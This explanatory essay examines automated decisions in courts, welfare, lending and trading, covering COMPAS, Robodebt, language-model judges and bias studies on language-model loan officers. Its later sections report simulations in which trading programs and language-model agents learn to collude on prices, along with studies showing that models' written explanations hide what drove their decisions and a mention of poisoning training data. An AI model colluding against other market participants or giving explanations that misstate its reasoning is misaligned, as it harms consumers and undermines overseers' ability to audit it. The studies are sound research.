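Agreement with people is a poor test of moral competence. A table of survey results would match public opinion perfectly but fail Semler's test of moral understanding, because it could not explain a verdict or extend it to a new case. Dickerson and colleagues cite several sets of ethics test questions and research that found gaps between models' stated moral beliefs and their choices. Their own checks come closer to testing competence, because they involved changing details that should not matter. Reordering the questions changed which patient Gemini 2.0 Flash preferred in 43% of the 14 choices, but changed none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's preferences.

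People also fail such checks. Keswani and colleagues took two of their comparisons from earlier research in which many participants changed their answers when they saw the same patients on another occasion. A fair test would give people and models the same repeated questions and count how often each group changed its answers. It would also need repeating for each new model, since developers have replaced the models tested in these experiments, and retraining can unintentionally change a model's preferences about patients who drink or have children.

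In studies that Dickerson and colleagues review, people often rate moral advice from language models as more balanced or empathetic than advice from humans, though they remain reluctant to give machines moral authority. Good ratings are weak evidence of good judgement, because readers see only one well-written answer. When a model chooses between two patients, readers cannot tell from that answer whether it would have favoured the other patient if the question had listed them in a different order.

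## What do machines decide in courts and public offices?

Courts and public offices vary widely in how much of a decision they leave to software. Risk scores inform rulings on bail and sentencing, but the judge decides. Australia's Robodebt scheme used a fixed formula to demand money from hundreds of thousands of people, often without an official considering the case. Language models can write a whole judgment, and researchers have compared their rulings with those of US federal judges. In real disputes so far, the models have mostly written drafts for a person to sign.

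### Risk scores for bail and sentencing

COMPAS, or Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions, is a statistical predictor that courts and prison services in several US states have used. Its developer, the private company Northpointe (now Equivant), keeps the formula secret. The 137-item questionnaire asks about matters such as past arrests, work, family and friends, but not about race. The software uses the answers to calculate scores from 1 to 10, including one for the risk of reoffending in general and one for the risk of violent offences. Nobody can observe every crime, so researchers who test the scores usually use rearrest within two years as a proxy for reoffending.

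The Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled on the use of these scores in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors had accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to fleeing from an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge mentioned his high COMPAS scores and sentenced him to six years in prison and five of supervision. Loomis argued that he could not check the score's secret formula, that the score described a group and not him, and that it improperly took sex into account.

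The court rejected Loomis's appeal because he could check the answers that went into the score and the trial judge had other reasons for the sentence. But it ruled that judges may not use a score to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, though they may consider it for other matters, such as the conditions of probation. Any report that contains a score must include warnings that the company does not disclose the weights, that some studies have questioned the scores' treatment of minorities, and that the tool was built for decisions about treatment and supervision. On paper, these limits keep COMPAS as decision support, but they are hard to enforce. A judge who has read that a defendant is high risk may give a longer sentence without mentioning the score, and the warnings don't specify how far to discount it.

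Two months before the ruling, Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016) published *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica. They followed more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those not arrested again within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Northpointe replied that the scores meant much the same for both groups. Of the defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again.

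### Why both sides could be right

ProPublica compared error rates, while Northpointe compared calibration. A score is calibrated if people with the same score have the same chance of being arrested again, whichever group they belong to. The invented example below uses a perfectly calibrated score with only two values, and it differs from the real data mainly in having rounder numbers.

| Out of 1,000 defendants in each group | Group A | Group B |
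|---|---|---|
| Labelled high risk | 600 | 400 |
| High risk and arrested again | 360 (60%) | 240 (60%) |
| Labelled low risk | 400 | 600 |
| Low risk and arrested again | 80 (20%) | 120 (20%) |
| **Base rate: everyone arrested again** | **440 (44%)** | **360 (36%)** |
| **Not arrested again, but labelled high risk** | **240 of 560 (43%)** | **160 of 640 (25%)** |
| **Arrested again, but labelled low risk** | **80 of 440 (18%)** | **120 of 360 (33%)** |

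A high-risk label means a 60% chance of arrest in both groups, but people who stay out of trouble are much more likely to get that label in Group A than in Group B. Suppose the court tries to fix this by moving 250 people in Group A from high risk to low. It doesn't know who will be arrested, so it picks them at random, and about 150 of them are later arrested. Of the 560 people in Group A who stay out of trouble, 140 are now labelled high risk, which is 25%, as in Group B. But a low-risk label now means a 35% chance of arrest in Group A, compared with 20% in Group B. Among people in Group A who are arrested again, the share who had been labelled low risk rises from 18% to 52%.

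Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the problem is general:

False positive rate = [b / (1 − b)] × [(1 − v) / v] × (1 − m)

Here *b* is the base rate, *v* is the share of people labelled high risk who are arrested again, and *m* is the share of people arrested again whom the score labelled low risk. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups but *b* is not, the false positive rates must differ, unless the score never wrongly labels anyone high risk. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan reached a similar result in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016).

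Defenders of calibration can point out that, in the table, two people with the same risk always get the same label. Group A has more false alarms because more of its members are in the high-risk band, and a judge who sees a score wants to know what it means for the person in court. This is a good argument if the base rates reflect how often people commit crimes, but they are rates of arrest. If police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will be arrested more often for the same conduct, and a score can be perfectly calibrated to arrests while overstating how much crime they commit. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble can also fairly complain that members of their group are mislabelled more often. Better software would reduce the errors, but as long as it makes some, a court has to choose between scores that mean the same thing for both groups and equal rates of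 false alarms.

COMPAS could satisfy either side's measure and still predict poorly. In *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism*, Dressel and Farid (2018) found that it was right about 65% of the time in the Florida data. The pooled answers of people recruited online, who read a short description of each defendant, were about as accurate. So was a formula that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

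### Robodebt

In Australia, welfare payments depend on what recipients earn each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported with their tax records to find those who had under-reported. The tax records gave income for a longer period, often a whole year, so the software divided it evenly among the fortnights. If the result was higher than the person had reported, and the person didn't explain the difference, the software calculated a debt. The scheme, which became known as Robodebt, used a fixed formula and no machine learning.

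Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150. A woman works for the first half of the year at A$2,000 a fortnight and claims nothing. She then loses the job, earns nothing, and correctly claims the full benefit. Her earnings for the year are A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight over 26 fortnights.

| Each fortnight | First half of the year | Second half of the year |
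|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Benefit paid | None | A$500 |
| Earnings assumed by the software | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit allowed on that assumption | Not relevant | A$75 |
| **Supposed overpayment** | **None** | **A$425** |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,525, and a 10% penalty raises it to A$6,077.50, although she owes nothing. The arithmetic is correct, and the error comes entirely from assuming that she earned the same amount all year. People with uneven earnings are also the most likely to need a benefit for part of the year.

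Before Robodebt, a mismatch with tax records was only a reason to investigate. Officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, spoke to the person and, if necessary, required employers to supply details. The Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), describes how this changed. By late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week. People had to disprove the figure, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, though the department's website had advised keeping them for only six months. The department left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters so that people had to respond online. Many notices went to old addresses, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of people had made contact. By 27 January 2017, the online system had used averaging to raise debts against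 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

A debt therefore went ahead unless somebody stopped it. The supposed debtor was best placed to do so, but might never have seen the letter and could not tell from it how the department had calculated the amount.

According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the commission called "removing the human element" a key factor in the harm. That explains the scale of the harm, but in the 2015 pilots staff processed cases by hand and still treated the tax data as proof of a debt when nobody replied. An official who has to apply a bad rule will make the same mistake as the software, only more slowly. The old system protected people because officers had to find out what those people had actually earned.

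In 2014 the government's own lawyers advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which requires actual fortnightly income. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging and wrongly said that the way officials assessed income would not change. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews official decisions, later cancelled some of the debts because an average could not prove that a debt existed. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other people with the same problem could not easily find out about them.

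The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without other evidence of steady earnings. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The court approved a settlement of about A$112 million. The judge saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and preferred to explain it as a "stuff-up" rather than a conspiracy.

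The Royal Commission then found "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One misled another department while it was preparing the Cabinet proposal, and the other misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an official watchdog, in 2017. The investigation cleared four other people and found too little admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution. In June, the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) replaced the earlier settlement with one that pays a further A$475 million, including to people who became mentally ill after the death of someone who had received a demand.

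The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, that departments publish their rules and algorithms for experts to examine, and that a public body audit such systems. These measures would have exposed the averaging rule early, since anyone could see the flaw by working through one example. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms since then protect individuals better but do little about the deeper causes. In this case, those causes included a government seeking savings and officials eager to deliver them.

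### A language model and 31 federal judges

Unlike COMPAS or the Robodebt formula, a language model can read both sides' arguments and write a ruling. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) compared one with human judges. They reused an experiment by the legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn, in which 31 US federal judges each had up to an hour to decide an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had supplied an army that committed atrocities, and the trial court had convicted him of aiding its crimes. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

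Spamann and Klöhn gave each judge a precedent that supported either upholding or overturning the conviction. They also varied the defendant, who either regretted the war and later worked for reconciliation or mocked the tribunal and showed no remorse. His character had no bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, and ran each of its four versions 25 times. The percentages below are calculated from the differences Posner and Saran report between the groups, which also include law students from a second study.

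| Defendant | Precedent supports | Judges who upheld the conviction | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathetic | Upholding | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | Upholding | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Sympathetic | Overturning | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Unsympathetic | Overturning | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Unlike GPT-4o, the judges were much more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran conclude that the model is a competent formalist, a judge who applies legal rules and ignores everything else. The human judges were closer to realists, who also respond to what seems right or sensible in the case.

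The table supports a weaker conclusion. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in about three-quarters of the runs where precedent favoured overturning it, so precedent influenced the model but the model did not consistently follow it. It may simply have favoured the lower court, as Posner and Saran suspect. Most of the gap between the model and the judges comes from the first row, which represents about ten judges. Judges were also legally free to reject the precedent.

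Instructions did little to change the model's approach. When the researchers told GPT-4o that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account, the model acknowledged the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them. When they told it to decide the sympathetic defendant's case as a legal realist, it upheld the conviction every time and gave policy reasons.

Posner and Saran also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. In 12 of 14 reruns, which included two of GPT-4o at other settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. But the gap between a model and the students could still be large. Gemini 3 Pro's rate of upholding convictions differed from the students' by an average of 33 percentage points, more than the 21 points between GPT-4o and the judges. At one temperature, the setting that controls randomness, GPT-4.1 came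 within seven points of the judges. At a slightly lower temperature, it tended to do the opposite of what the precedent recommended. A court that adopted GPT-4.1 would therefore be choosing a judicial philosophy when it chose the temperature, probably without knowing it.

Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o failed to do so because they had to shorten the longest documents to fit the model's limits. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the details about the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

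Posner and Saran lean towards thinking the model is a worse judge than the humans, because it decided like students, and few people think students would make better judges than professionals. But students might be worse overall and still handle one question better, if experience teaches judges to trust reactions that the law tells them to ignore. A single case cannot settle whether the model is better or worse, especially one where experts disagreed about the right answer. The real tribunal's appeal judges overturned the conviction, and a later panel rejected the legal rule they had relied on.

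### Language models in real disputes

The American Arbitration Association, a private body that resolves disputes outside court, introduced an "AI arbitrator" in November 2025. As the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) explains, it handles construction disputes between two parties that involve only documents, so nobody has to judge whether a witness is lying. Both parties must agree to use it. The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* sets out the steps:

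1. The parties submit their claims and evidence.
2. The AI summarises them, and each party checks that the summary is accurate.
3. The AI analyses the claims and evidence, applies the law and drafts an award with references to the documents.
4. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary, and issues the award.

The name is therefore misleading. No award exists until a human arbitrator issues it, and according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator*, this person can challenge the draft and remains responsible for the decision. The second step is a useful safeguard because a party can correct a misunderstanding before it affects the result. According to a fact sheet from the American Arbitration Association (2025), the process saves at least 35% in cost and 20% to 25% in time. How much independent judgement the arbitrator adds depends on whether they read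 the evidence or mainly the draft, and reading more presumably reduces the savings.

In 2025, two US federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors. FedScoop reported that the errors included misquotations and references to people who were not parties to the case. After Senator Charles Grassley asked for an explanation, both judges said staff had used AI, according to Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025). In Wingate's court, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. The drafts had entered the public record without the usual review, and both judges said they had since tightened their procedures.

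A judge was formally responsible for each ruling, but the litigants found the mistakes, as ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members* reports. They could do this because court orders are public, cite their sources and go to lawyers with a strong interest in checking them. People who received a Robodebt notice had none of these advantages.

Judges' chambers have no common policy on AI. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* describes a March 2026 survey in which about a third of the judges who responded allowed or encouraged people in their chambers to use AI, 20% banned it and nearly 18% discouraged it. According to the survey, AI was not yet a routine part of most judges' decisions. In February 2026, a federal appeals court commented on a trial judge who told a newspaper about using AI in an election case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit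 Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI in Judicial Decisionmaking* (2026) quotes the court's warning, taken from Senator Grassley, that AI "must not be a substitute for legal judgment".

### Do Estonia and China have robot judges?

Estonia's Ministry of Justice said in a 2022 statement, *Estonia does not develop AI Judge*, that there was no project to design a robot judge and that it was looking at ways to automate procedural steps. Articles about AI often claim that Estonia already has a robot judge for small claims. The story goes back to a 2019 report in the magazine *Wired* that the country was designing one for disputes worth less than €7,000.

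Chinese courts use software extensively, for example to find similar cases and draft documents, and some have put animated "virtual judges" online to answer questions about procedure. But in December 2022 the Supreme People's Court, the country's highest, instructed courts that AI must not decide cases in place of judges, however advanced it becomes, and that its output is only for reference. The instruction doesn't show how often judges sign drafts without changing them, and the same uncertainty applies to the human arbitrator in New York.

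### What judging requires besides the right result

Even a program that predicted every ruling correctly would not do everything people expect of a judge, such as hearing the parties. Loomis could correct the facts behind his score but could not dispute how they were weighted, and many Robodebt recipients were never heard at all. A language model at least processes each side's arguments. Whether that counts as hearing them depends partly on whether the model understands anything, but a party can test the weaker requirement that arguments affect the ruling by changing an important one and checking whether the ruling changes.

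Judges also give reasons, but these may not show what led to their decisions. None of the 31 judges mentioned sympathy, although it seems to have affected their decisions, and three wrote reasons that supported the opposite of the result they chose. GPT-4o made no such errors. But it gave policy arguments for a ruling it would have made without them, which suggests that it can also write reasons that didn't produce its decision. Written reasons are still worth requiring from both, because an appeal court can check whether they justify the result even if they didn't cause it.

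The hardest requirement to automate may be knowing when to depart from a rule. Posner and Saran discuss a study of bail in New York, where the law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would fail to return to court. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in 2018 that a statistical predictor could have cut the number of people jailed by 41.9% with no increase in crime. The figure is partly guesswork, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. Part of the predictor's advantage arose because many judges also considered the seriousness of the crime and public safety. A formalist would say these judges were disobeying the law, while a realist might say they were making a badly drafted law workable.

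Both views have some force, but a departure from a rule is much easier to defend if the judge admits to it. A judge who writes that a rule would be unjust in a particular case gives other courts a reason they can accept or reject. The judges who favoured the remorseful general gave no such reason, so their flexibility is hard to distinguish from bias.

People who favour automation reply that human judges are slow and inconsistent. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, found that one immigration judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Differences between the applicants could not plausibly explain a gap that large. Some judges and scholars hope that language models could make rulings more objective, but Pruss and Allen reject this hope in *Against AI Jurisprudence*. A speaker at a panel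 reported in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT Replace Judges?* cited research suggesting that anyone could plant false information in a model's training data by spending $60 on expired web domains. If every court used the same model, its rulings might be consistent, but every court would also repeat its mistakes.

Posner and Saran can imagine AI settling low-stakes disputes in which the rules apply mechanically, with human judges reviewing the results. In 2015, welfare debts might have looked ideal for this, since each claim was fairly small and involved only arithmetic. Robodebt also had human review, and the tribunal members who heard appeals got the law right. Their rulings changed the result for the people who appealed, but officials went on using the formula, even though the law required the government to apply its policy with due regard to such rulings.

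## What do machines decide about money?

Lenders use statistical models to score loan applications, and software can refuse the weaker ones without anyone reading them. Automated trading has traditionally followed fixed rules, but some firms now use programs that learn from their own profits and losses. Language models are newer to lending and trading, and most of what we know about how they do either comes from tests with invented loan applications and simulated markets.

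### From application to refusal

A credit score estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan. A lender or credit agency uses past borrowers' records to set a weight for each fact about an applicant, and can then convert the weights into points. On an invented scorecard, everyone starts with 540. One applicant gets 40 points for missing no payments in two years, 25 for using less than half of her available credit and 15 for three years in the same job, which brings her to 620. On this scale, a score of 600 means that four borrowers repay for every one who defaults, and each extra 20 points doubles that ratio. At 620 the ratio is eight to one, so her chance of default is one in nine, or about 11%.

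Suppose she asks for $10,000. If she repays, the lender earns $1,000 after its costs. If she defaults, it loses 60% of the loan.

Expected loss = chance of default × share lost × amount lent = 11.1% × 60% × $10,000 = $667

Expected profit = chance of repayment × $1,000 − expected loss = $889 − $667 = $222

The lender should approve the loan because the applicant's score of 620 is above the break-even score of about 612, at which the default risk is 14.3%. Without the 40 points for punctual payment, she would have a score of 580 and a one-in-three chance of default, and the lender would expect to lose $1,333. Once managers make the break-even score the cut-off, software can compare each new score with it and send out the refusals.

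The next table applies the same profit and loss to 1,000 applicants, 200 each at default risks of 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%.

| Highest default risk the lender accepts | Loans | Defaults | Refused, but would have repaid | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 400 | 14 | 460 | $302,000 |
| 10% | 600 | 34 | 280 | $362,000 |
| 20% | 800 | 74 | 120 | $282,000 |
| 40% (everyone) | 1,000 | 154 | 0 | −$78,000 |

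At the most profitable cut-off, 280 of the 400 people refused would have repaid. Accepting the 20% group would give loans to 160 people who would repay, but another 40 would default, and the lender would lose $80,000 overall. Defaulting would also harm those 40 borrowers. The lender could instead charge the group more. It would break even if each repaid loan earned $1,500, as long as the higher price did not cause more defaults.

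A real lender cannot fill in the fourth column because it sees which borrowers default, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. Similarly, nobody can observe how an unused liver would have worked. The lender's records therefore show the cost of being too lenient but not the cost of being too strict. It could learn the latter by approving a few randomly chosen applicants below the cut-off, though this would lead to some extra defaults.

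One company often calculates the credit score and another sets the cut-off, so each can say that the other made the decision. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that the score can itself count as the decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

### Unequal refusals

US lenders reported about 10 million applications for home loans in 2023. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives the refusal rates for standard loans to buy a home: 16.6% for Black applicants, 12.0% for Hispanic white applicants, 9.0% for Asian applicants and 5.8% for non-Hispanic white applicants. It cites research in which gaps remained between applicants with similar credit scores, incomes, debts and loan sizes. These figures describe lenders' final decisions, which involve both software and staff, so they cannot show how much of the gap comes from the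 software.

Credit scores also raise the problem that divided ProPublica and Northpointe over COMPAS. If one group defaults more often than another, but a given score means the same default risk in both, lenders will usually refuse a larger share of the first group's reliable borrowers. Default rates can differ because groups have different savings or job security, and a lender's formula cannot correct those differences.

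Lenders already use AI to classify documents and assess risk. Agarwal and colleagues cite a survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024, mostly from outside suppliers. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy mortgages from US lenders, issued frameworks in December 2025 and April 2026 that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems. Language models, however, are not standard as stand-alone credit models and usually make worse predictions from tables of figures than established methods do, according to *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026). They are more useful for extracting facts from documents, which lenders can then feed into an ordinary credit score.

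### Language models as loan officers

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether a neighbourhood's racial make-up affects a language model's decisions. They took 8,373 real mortgage applications that lenders had refused and gave four small open models two versions of each. One version described the actual neighbourhood, where many residents were Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the other described a mostly white neighbourhood of similar relative income in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were the same in both.

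Three of the four models refused the original applications significantly more often than the altered ones. The largest gap was for Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the altered ones. Mistral-7B refused both versions almost equally often, but its reasons differed. Among the New York applications it refused in both versions, it cited "Other", which an applicant cannot fix or dispute, for 51.3% in Hispanic neighbourhoods and 7.7% in white ones. A version of Llama adapted for finance cited credit history more often in some minority neighbourhoods, although the prompt contained no credit history.

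Telling the models to be fair did not reliably help. Telling Llama-3.1 to ignore the neighbourhood cut its average gap from 12.0 percentage points to 5.6, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner raised the gap to 14.1.

The prompts stated the share of minority residents but left out credit scores and savings, so the models had little other information to use. The researchers also put every prompt in a format that most of the models had not learned, which may have weakened the fairness instructions, and they tested no large commercial models. Their results are still a good reason not to give a model the racial make-up of a neighbourhood and then ask it to ignore it. Leaving the figure out is more reliable, though an address may reveal much the same information.

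Tripathy and Buckmann, of the Bank of England, wrote 1,500 pairs of invented applications, with credit scores, that differed only in the applicant's name. One name in each pair was common among Black Americans and the other among white Americans. Google's Gemma 3 approved both groups at the same rate and with the same confidence, but the names still affected the model's internal states. The researchers measured the average difference between these states for the two groups, magnified it, and added it back at a middle layer. This reversed nearly all decisions of some kinds.

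The researchers multiplied the difference by as much as 40, so the experiment shows that the information can affect a decision, but not that it does in ordinary use. This effect matters more if somebody alters the system. In the same study, a second language model rewrote the prompt until Gemma became biased against applicants with Black-associated names, although nobody had explicitly asked for a biased result. A lender that edits a model's prompt after testing it should therefore test it again.

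Other tests found differences in the opposite direction. In *White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 18 newer models to rate an application for a $10,000 loan from 0 to 100. The applicant's job, income, savings and credit score stayed the same, but the stated race, sex, age, citizenship and education varied. On average, Black applicants scored 0.94 points higher than white ones, women 0.53 higher than men, and people with degrees 1.54 higher than people without. Claude Sonnet 5, however, rated Black applicants lower than white ones.

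These effects are small, but a cut-off can magnify them. White men without degrees had an average rating of 75.9 and Black women with degrees 78.8, so a bank that approved ratings of 77 or more would treat many otherwise identical people differently. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans for ethnic minority applicants about six percentage points more often. Its explanations mentioned ethnicity in only 1.7% of cases, so anyone who relied on them to check for discrimination would have missed it.

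The studies tested different models and signalled race in different ways, so we cannot tell which difference explains their conflicting results. The results rule out a general claim that language models favour or disfavour minority borrowers. A lender would have to test its own model, with its own prompt and the facts its applicants supply.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Trading programs can act much faster than their supervisors. The standard example is Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software made unintended trades for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The program followed fixed instructions and did not learn.

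The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates brokers, and its *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault to a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Knight had stopped using one of the program's functions, called Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 its programmers moved the part that counted how many shares the program had already bought, and did not retest Power Peg afterwards. In July 2012 they reused Power Peg's on-switch for a new function. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers.

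When the market opened, orders for the new function switched on Power Peg on that server. Power Peg's count of what it had traded no longer worked, so it kept sending orders after it had bought or sold enough. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and owing $3.15 billion of other shares.

Knight's staff had chances to intervene, although people often cite the case to show that humans are too slow to supervise machines. Nobody could have approved each trade at about 1,500 a second. But from 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened, senior staff saw a large position building up in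 an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and nothing connected it to the program that sent the orders.

The staff also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. They searched for the cause while the program kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then began running Power Peg too.

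Knight's staff were on the loop, meaning that they were watching and could in principle have switched the software off, but they did not know what they were seeing or what they were supposed to do. The SEC found that Knight had broken a rule requiring brokers to have automatic controls that block erroneous orders and orders beyond preset financial limits. According to NYU Law's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, the firm paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

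A simple limit on the firm's total exposure would have stopped the trading even if no one understood the fault. Knight already shut down some of its other trading strategies automatically when their losses grew too large. The SEC also thought that a second technician checking the installation could have prevented the episode.

### Programs that learn to hold back

Trading programs can also cause harm while working as intended. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) simulated programs that learned by trial and error to trade like a cartel, although nobody had told them to and they could not communicate. The programs held back from trading on their information, so prices stayed too far from the asset's true value. When sellers set prices, algorithmic collusion instead keeps prices high.

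To see why that pays, suppose two programs know that a share is worth $12 more than its current price. Every 1,000 shares they order raises the price by $1, and both pay the final price.

| | Program A buys | Program B buys | Price rises by | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 4,000 | 4,000 | $8.00 | $16,000 | $16,000 |
| Both hold back | 3,000 | 3,000 | $6.00 | $18,000 | $18,000 |
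| A cheats | 4,500 | 3,000 | $7.50 | $20,250 | $13,500 |

A and B both earn more if they both hold back, but each could earn still more by cheating, so a cartel normally needs a way to punish cheating. If A cheats and B responds by competing for the next two rounds, A gains $2,250 once and then loses $2,000 twice, which leaves A $1,750 worse off.

The programs in the simulation used Q-learning, a method that stores an estimated value for each possible order in each situation. After every round, the program updates the estimate for the order it has just placed:

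New estimate = 99% of the old estimate + 1% of (profit this round + 0.95 × best estimate for the next situation)

The programs choose orders at random at first, then increasingly choose the order with the highest estimate. Each program receives the asset's current value and the previous round's value and price, but not what the other program ordered.

Dou and colleagues found two ways in which such programs come to trade less aggressively. One requires a market where prices reveal a lot about the programs' orders, with little random trading by others and many investors who ignore news about the asset. The previous price then shows roughly how aggressively the programs traded, and they learn that small orders pay best after a moderate price movement and large orders pay best after a big one. As a result, an aggressive order moves the price and sets off a short burst of competition, which works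 as a punishment even if none of the programs understands this or intends it as a threat. Profits were about 10% above the competitive level, and the extra profit disappeared when the researchers removed the previous price from the programs' inputs.

In markets with more random trading, the programs place smaller orders because of a flaw in how they learn. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program places a large order just as other people happen to buy the same asset. The price jumps, the program loses heavily, and its estimate of the profit from large orders falls so far that it rarely places one again. A lucky order raises the estimate too far, but the program then repeats the order and soon corrects the error. Bad luck therefore eliminates large orders one by one, even though they would have been profitable on average. All of the programs end up placing smaller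 orders, and each benefits because the others do the same.

Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" in a newspaper column, *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, asking how there can be a secret agreement without an agreement, or wrongdoing without intent. He has a point about the timid programs, which are making a mistake. But other investors face the same worse prices whether or not anyone intended them. Competition law depends mainly on evidence of communication or shared intent, so it may not cover either mechanism.

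Tran and Yu (2026) agree in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* that high profits alone do not prove collusion, and they tested for punishment. They copied a running simulation, forced one trader in the copy to cheat for a round, and compared its rival's next moves in the two versions. In their main market, Q-learning traders did not react, and cheating was profitable. That fits Dou and colleagues' theory, because this market had no investors who ignore the news. With less random trading, rivals did react, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. The evidence that trading programs hold back from competing is therefore stronger than the evidence that they punish one another for cheating.

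The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding past prices from the programs might break up a cartel that relies on punishment, but it would not fix timidity. Developers could address timidity by changing the learning method so that a program also updates its estimates for orders it did not place. This change removed the bias in Tran and Yu's tests.

Nobody has shown that either mechanism operates in a real market. Dou and colleagues' programs needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, which no firm could afford with real money. But Dou and colleagues point out that hedge funds often train trading programs first in simulated markets, where no money is at stake.

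### AI agents that spend and trade

Firms are beginning to let AI agents set prices, negotiate and trade. Unlike a Q-learner, a language model can start without practice, from a description of the market and an instruction to make money. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 agents quickly came to set prices above the competitive level, and small changes in the prompt moved those prices up or down. The survey notes that most evidence on collusion comes from simulations and that few researchers have watched agents trade together in a live market.

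Newer models do not necessarily behave this way. In Tran and Yu's trading market, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as a competitive trader should. Of nine models that set prices, only GPT-5.2 punished a rival for cheating. Most of the agents that wrote about starting a price war never started one. Some models appeared to collude only because they ignored how busy the market was or fixated on particular numbers. Changing the currency unit could also change whether a model appeared to collude.

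*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that language models kept prices high when they were alike and equally patient, and that most differences between them weakened the collusion. A difference in size could strengthen it, because the smaller model followed the larger one's price. The agents also responded to a plain instruction to avoid collusion, which a Q-learner could not process. Such an instruction is an easy precaution for firms, though the lending experiments show how unreliable these instructions can be.

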